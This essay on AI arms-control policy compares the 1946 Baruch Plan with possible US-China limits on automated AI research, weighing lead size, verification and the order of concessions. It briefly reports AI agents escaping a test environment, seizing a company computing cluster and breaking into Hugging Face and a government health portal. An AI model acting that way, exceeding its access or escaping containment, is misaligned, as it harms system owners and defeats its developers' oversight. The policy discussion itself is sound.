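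Scher and colleagues also describe a slower route in six stages, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and publish limited information about chips and research. They would then give each other confidential yearly lists of their most consequential systems and the locations of their data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. Commitments to limits would follow in the third stage and the full treaty in the fourth. Both sides would take each of these steps together. They would give up little in the early steps, so neither would need much trust to begin. But those steps would not slow automated research, and if the loop Amodei describes is already working, AI systems could change a great deal in the meantime.

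*AI 2040*, by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal and describes a scenario in which the United States and China sign it in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The group hopes that nobody will then need to race in secret, because everyone can see what everyone else is doing.

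The leader would give up more under this proposal than under any of the others. It would have to publish its methods, which are what a follower most wants, and it could not take them back. The follower would publish too, but less of what it revealed would be new to the leader. In return the leader would learn whether its rival was automating research, which an American official might value more than a lead that the authors expect to be small. They also write of "mutually assured compute destruction", apparently meaning that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. Each side would need to know where the other's data centres were, so the plan would use the danger that the Soviet Union saw in inspection to enforce the agreement.

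### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have been discussing something much smaller. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that after Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Guo announced that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides' economic negotiators discussed AI again in September, a few days before Xi visited Washington.

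At that summit the governments announced what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, along with a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Under the White House's timetable, the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese Foreign Ministry said the "next round" would be in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, so Beijing seems to count earlier conversations as part of the dialogue. The meeting appears not to have taken place by 7 October 2026.

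Bessent said that future talks could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, and how to stop cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading. He did not name limits on US or Chinese research as a topic. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two powers to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. They thought a system for reporting incidents was more likely.

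Even an agreement to tell each other about AI incidents would have to be carried out in order. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one told the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital.

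Both countries would have the same duty to report, but it would probably burden the leader more at first, because more capable systems can cause more serious incidents. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Beijing would learn something about American systems' capabilities from an honest report of such an incident. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Still, the United States would be disclosing one incident at a time and could stop whenever it liked, so it would risk much less than by opening its laboratories.

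Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that believes it can catch up has good reason to delay any limit that would lock in its present position. If the leading country also believes this, it has good reason to want the limit soon.

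## Where the comparison between 1946 and AI holds and where it fails

The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic test. By most current estimates, China is less than a year behind the United States in AI. A country with so short a lead is in a weaker position to make demands, but some other differences between the two cases make agreement easier.

### Who makes the comparison, and why

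Zaidi and Dafoe chose the early atomic years because governments then faced a powerful technology they barely understood, and because influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on it. They warned against drawing a simple lesson from the Baruch Plan's failure. It is a single case, and one large shock might have changed the outcome, so they preferred to study how officials formed their beliefs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the pages where they list the main differences between AI and the bomb.

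Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many concern the International Atomic Energy Agency, later arms treaties or the regulation of nuclear power, and she names only five on the early atomic years. She argues that the history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers warnings and shows that governments once took radical ideas seriously. That is fair, but the question of who goes first depends more on how similar the two cases are, because a follower's answer to a leader's demand will depend on how far behind it is and what it would have to reveal.

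She mentions the Cold War, sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics when summarizing why support for the Baruch Plan eroded, but not the plan's stages, which Zaidi and Dafoe count among the basic strategic obstacles.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue, as Hatz reports it, that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. This applies to the order of steps, but also to a limit that both sides accept on the same day, since that can preserve a lead too. It applies less well to countries that are not rivals, most of which accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

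The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI takes the 1946 plan as a model. In a funding appeal, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, its president, Guerreschi, calls for a powerful intergovernmental organisation and hopes that a more effective and inclusive treaty-making process will avoid the failures of 1946. Elsewhere Guerreschi describes a private campaign to win over people with influence on Trump's AI policy, including JD Vance, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Including more countries would not have rescued the original plan, because the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most, was already taking part in the negotiations.

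Others describe a generous leader and a fearful follower. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post that compares the plan with a pause in AI development, describes a rival afraid of losing its own chance at the technology. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Both explanations fit part of the Soviet case, but neither explains the Soviet offers of 1947 and 1948, when Moscow accepted international inspectors but still wanted the bomb banned by the time inspection began.

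### How large the lead is

For 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that had tested an atomic bomb. No country has that kind of monopoly in AI. American companies make the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, while Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. People therefore often use the gap between closed and open-weight models as a rough measure of the American lead.

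In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for particular skills.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. In June 2026 the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is how long ago the leading closed models were at 51, but it is easy to misread as the time an open model will need to reach 60.

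| Comparison | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic tests | 49 months | The Soviet Union behind the United States |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | Best open models behind best closed ones, on average, in early 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability | 6–7 months | The top open model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026 |
| Epoch AI, understanding furniture assembly | About 7 months | Open models behind closed ones in a test using photographs |
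| yaroslavvb, general ability | 3.4 months | GLM-5.2 behind GPT-5.4 at the same score |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four months, the lag would be seven or eight. However, the post also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and so exaggerate the gap.

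None of these figures covers models a company keeps to itself. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers to the public. A leader could then be much further ahead than public tests show.

Even an eight-month lead in AI would be only about a sixth as long as the atomic lead, and the follower would already have most of the technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old one has enormous strategic effect, whereas the value of AI rises continuously. A country using last winter's models is at a disadvantage but is not unarmed.

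A short lead makes the follower less likely to accept limits first, because it would be trading the prospect of near-equality within a year for a promise. The leader has less to lose from equal terms than the United States had in 1946, when it would have given up a monopoly on the bomb.

### Whether a treaty could arrive before the follower does

The Soviet Union tested its bomb 15 months after the UN commission gave up, so a treaty could in principle have come before the test. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the war.

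If talks on AI also took two years and the follower stayed four months behind, it would reach the leader's present level 20 months before the talks ended. A treaty negotiated at that pace would come too late to keep the follower from getting what the leader has today, and could only set a limit above both sides' present levels.

Baruch asked the Soviet Union never to acquire a weapon that the United States had already used. An AI agreement could instead cover systems that neither Washington nor Beijing has built yet, which is probably the most helpful difference between the cases. Each country would be giving up the same thing, so there would be less reason to insist that one go first. This advantage disappears if the limit covers something only one country has, such as a kind of automated research that American companies already use and Chinese companies do not.

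The leader can also try to slow the follower down while the two negotiate. The United States tried this in the 1940s by buying up uranium, and Groves trusted the policy far too much. Anthropic is similarly confident about chips, calling American export controls "incredibly successful" and saying Chinese companies have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because chips come from a few factories that governments can watch, while Groves had to guess how much uranium lay under Soviet soil. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive", even with far less computing power.

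Secrecy may not preserve the lead for long either. According to Hatz, Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project and concluded that key ideas in AI would leak even from laboratories as secure as Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind.

The Institute for Progress recommends extending the American lead to give the United States "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of automated research. Some theory supports this. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues, who modelled races to build risky technologies, found particular dangers when competitors were closely matched. However, a follower cannot be sure that the leader will use the extra time for safety, and the leader would use its leverage on the follower.

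### What an outsider could see

In 1946 no outsider could see a Soviet reactor, because the country was closed. An inspector would have recognised one easily, but only after reaching it. The common claim that inspectors could see a reactor but cannot see software leaves out this problem of access. Zaidi and Dafoe add that many American policymakers were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

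Large data centres draw enormous amounts of electricity, and companies usually announce them, so their locations are much less secret than those of Soviet uranium mines were. A follower that admitted inspectors would not be giving away a new list of targets, which makes inspection easier to accept than it was for Stalin.

It is much harder to establish what happens inside the building. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model, or run an AI system that is designing the next experiment. To learn how far a company had automated its research, an inspector would have to examine records showing whether people or AI systems proposed the experiments, wrote the code and judged the results. Those records contain the research itself, which is what the company most wants to hide.

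Outsiders also can't easily tell from the models' performance how far AI research has been automated. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests show its recent models improving faster than before, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Automation could be well advanced without yet showing in the models. The institute wants Congress to require companies to be more open about automated research, because even the federal government depends heavily on what they choose to publish.

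Some advocates think the problem is largely solved. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine the hardware. It compares conducting a secret training run under such a system to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That seems plausible for a large run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks. It is less convincing for automated research, because much of that could consist of small experiments and ordinary-looking use of a finished model.

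The Institute for Progress proposes building a fully verifiable data centre, setting up sites to test verification hardware, and offering prizes for better methods, which suggests that much of the technology is not ready. Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if governments focus on chips and prepare in advance. She also cites Sastry and colleagues on the limits of that approach. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of a trained model that someone can copy and release.

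Röhrlich points out that this difference is often exaggerated, because the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work was never clear and most proliferation crises were arguments about where it lay. An AI treaty would have the same problem, and the line would move faster. For now, the lack of a good test makes a follower less willing to be inspected first, since it would have to expose valuable research to prove a point that the leader might still dispute.

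### What the leader would have to give up

Gromyko could demand that the United States destroy its bombs, but the leader in AI has no similar stockpile. A company could delete its best model, but it could not easily prove that no copy remained, and its staff would know how to train another.

The nearest equivalent to the American concession would be a halt in production, in which the leader would keep its existing models and stop some of its work on better ones. A halt is easy to start and reverse, so the leader would risk less by going first than the United States would have by scrapping its bombs. The follower would also get less reassurance, because the leader would keep its head start.

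Whether the follower can safely wait depends on what happens to that head start. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can strike back after being attacked, but they see no obvious plateau for AI. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of the software tasks AI can do has been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a four-month lead means that the leader's systems can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as the follower's. The same four-month lead would mean tasks twice as long if the doubling time were four months, as some recent estimates suggest, and four times as long if automated research cut it to two months.

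American bomb production raised a similar worry in the 1940s, but a bomb did not help to build the next bomb, whereas an AI system could help to build its successor. The side that is behind in AI therefore has even more reason than the Soviet Union had to refuse limits that apply to it first, though it also has good reason to want both sides to stop early.

### Whether the leader has its own reason to stop

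An American atomic bomb in storage posed little danger to the United States. American leaders worried about other countries' bombs, and apart from the cost of an arms race, they had little reason to limit their own unless the Soviets did something in return.

AI may be different from the 1946 case. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress examined the letter's argument and found real but uncertain evidence that companies are getting closer to automating their research. It thought the argument that this would be dangerous rested more on qualitative reasoning.

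The danger it describes would begin with the developer, which could lose control of its own systems if its models improved much faster than its methods for monitoring them. OpenAI has already had a small version of this problem. Before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they broke out of their test environment and took over one of the company's own computing clusters. A leading developer that takes this risk seriously gains something by slowing down even if its rival does nothing, which was hardly true of American disarmament in 1946.

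That gives the leader less need to bind its rival first and makes it easier to explain a first step at home. It also gives the follower some reason to believe that a proposed limit is about safety. But both countries have to see the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the accident risks from AI might seem "subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic", whereas everyone had seen photographs of Hiroshima. The July incident has made those risks easier to picture, though it was nothing like the destruction of a city. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima persuaded the world's leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop it.

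According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. These powers may not even share a goal. Chan (2026) testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would deprive Beijing of little that it wants. A ban on automated research would be less welcome, because the same research improves the ordinary systems that Chinese companies sell.

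### Who can make the promise

The American government owned the bombs, the plants and the laboratories in 1946, and could have closed any of them. Private companies now own the most advanced AI models, and Zaidi and Dafoe expected these companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. A president who promised to limit automated research would first need a way to make several companies comply.

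China may be better prepared for this than the United States. The Carnegie Endowment says that over the past four years Beijing has introduced the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world, including mandatory registration and testing of models. The rules it describes do not cover the automation of research, but officials could extend the existing process to include it. In the United States, the Institute for Progress is still asking Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly.

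If Washington asked Beijing to limit its research first, China might be able to act at once, while the American half of the bargain waited for Congress. Baruch's offer had the same weakness because it needed the Senate's consent. The delay would make the demand harder for Beijing to accept. It might also make the demand more tempting for an American administration, which could ask for Chinese limits before settling any of its own.

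One advantage of private ownership is that a company can take a first step without a treaty or a Senate vote. The Institute for Progress lists Altman, Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, formerly the head of Google DeepMind, among those who have said they would support managing the pace of development. But none of them can make promises for a competitor, and a company that has published an open model cannot take it back if its government later signs an agreement.

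### Equal first disclosures

Bush wanted every country to open its laboratories to foreign scientists before anyone gave up anything else. An AI version could begin with sharing safety findings. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States may lead in tests and safeguards for dangerous models, but it calls this lead "far from guaranteed" and says both countries would gain from sharing what they find. This exchange would be more even than an exchange of training methods, in which the leader would give away much more than it received.

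MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour an even more modest approach, in which the two governments' experts would exchange good technical practice without negotiating over it, and would leave export controls, open models and access to American systems off the agenda. This would not limit anyone's research. Neither side would have to go first, because neither would take on obligations to the other.

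The best objection to equal disclosure is that safety knowledge is not always harmless. A test of whether a model can break into a bank also shows how to get the model to try. Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, Ding found that the more complex technologies required close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Equal disclosure therefore remains workable for incident reports and simple tests, but becomes difficult at about the point where it would reveal how far a country had automated its research.

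### Starting on the same day

In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring prohibition and control into force together. The offer failed partly because inspection would have taken years and disarmament only months. With AI, the gap could be much shorter, because governments could stop large new training runs and register the biggest data centres within days, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes.

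*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China cap the electrical capacity of the data centres they add, a cruder limit that would be even easier to check. Building large data centres is slow and visible, so neither side could gain much by cheating in the first few weeks. The post argues that AI systems improving their successors would need a huge amount of new capacity, and that even a coarse agreement would cause a significant delay.

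The two governments would still have to decide what counts as an equal cap. Suppose the leader has 20 gigawatts and the follower has 5. If each may add 5 gigawatts, they end up with 25 and 10, and the leader goes from having four times the follower's capacity to two and a half times. If each may add a quarter of what it has, the leader keeps four times the follower's capacity. The leader would presumably define an equal cap as the same percentage increase for both, while the follower would define it as the same number of added gigawatts.

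A more serious objection is that a cap on new data centers would leave companies free to automate research in the ones they already have, and better methods would get more out of the same chips. A common starting date works better for hardware than it did for the bomb, but it doesn't solve the problem for automated research, because nobody could yet confirm that both sides had stopped.

### Smaller steps

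Dividing obligations lowers the trust each side needs, as the example with the leader and follower showed. The Institute for Progress proposes a useful way to divide them. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company could carry on until it crossed a threshold, and would then have to move computing power and staff into making AI safer or putting existing systems to wider use.

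The institute designed its thresholds mainly for American policy, but two rivals could adopt the same ones. Each would agree to a future limit that might never apply, which is easier than stopping something today. A stated threshold would also be much clearer than anything Baruch offered. Röhrlich's account of the nuclear rules gives some support to starting modestly, since governments ended up with the instruments they were willing to accept, which were not the most reliable ones.

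However, someone would have to decide when a company had crossed a threshold, and the 1946 negotiators never settled who should judge that a stage was complete. The leader would also probably reach each threshold first, which might please the follower but would tempt the leader to set the thresholds high or dispute the measurements.

Speed is the greater difficulty. If two governments needed six months to agree on each step and verify it, six steps would take three years. The Institute for Progress cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR forecast that over 99 per cent of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. If the company leaders are right, the process would end too late. Small steps remain a good idea only if the early ones include some limit on research, which governments would most like to leave until the end.

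### A first step by the leader

In 1946 Joliot-Curie asked the United States to stop making bombs during the talks, and Eberstadt refused. The equivalent request today would be for American companies to slow their automated research before China agrees to anything.

*America First*, a Substack post, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that only one country can produce a model at the frontier. It notes that some of the people who say a slowdown needs China's agreement, because China would otherwise overtake, also give reasons to doubt how well Chinese companies would do without American models to learn from. Anthropic's remarks about distillation are an example. If Chinese companies depend on copying American models, they should slow down when American companies do.

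The effect could be large. If a leader four months ahead halved its pace, a follower that worked independently would catch up in eight months. A follower that got half of its progress from copying the leader would slow to three-quarters speed and need sixteen months. The leader would have another eight months to work on safety and see whether the follower was willing to respond.

This remedy has a better chance than it had in 1946, because the leader could benefit from its own restraint and could speed up again fairly easily. But the calculation depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. The companies that complain most about distillation also compete with Chinese models, and the Carnegie Endowment expects that some future breakthroughs in testing and safety could come from China. If copying accounts for only a tenth of the follower's pace, the sixteen months shrink to about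 nine. The follower might also doubt that the leader had slowed down, since it would have no good way to check.

Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thinks Truman lost bargaining advantage by committing the United States to international control in late 1945 without getting anything in return. An American negotiator could make the same objection to slowing automated AI research without a concession from China. But Truman had nothing to fear from his own bombs, whereas a president who thought automated research was getting out of hand would want to slow it down whatever China did. The president could still bargain with other things, such as chip sales.
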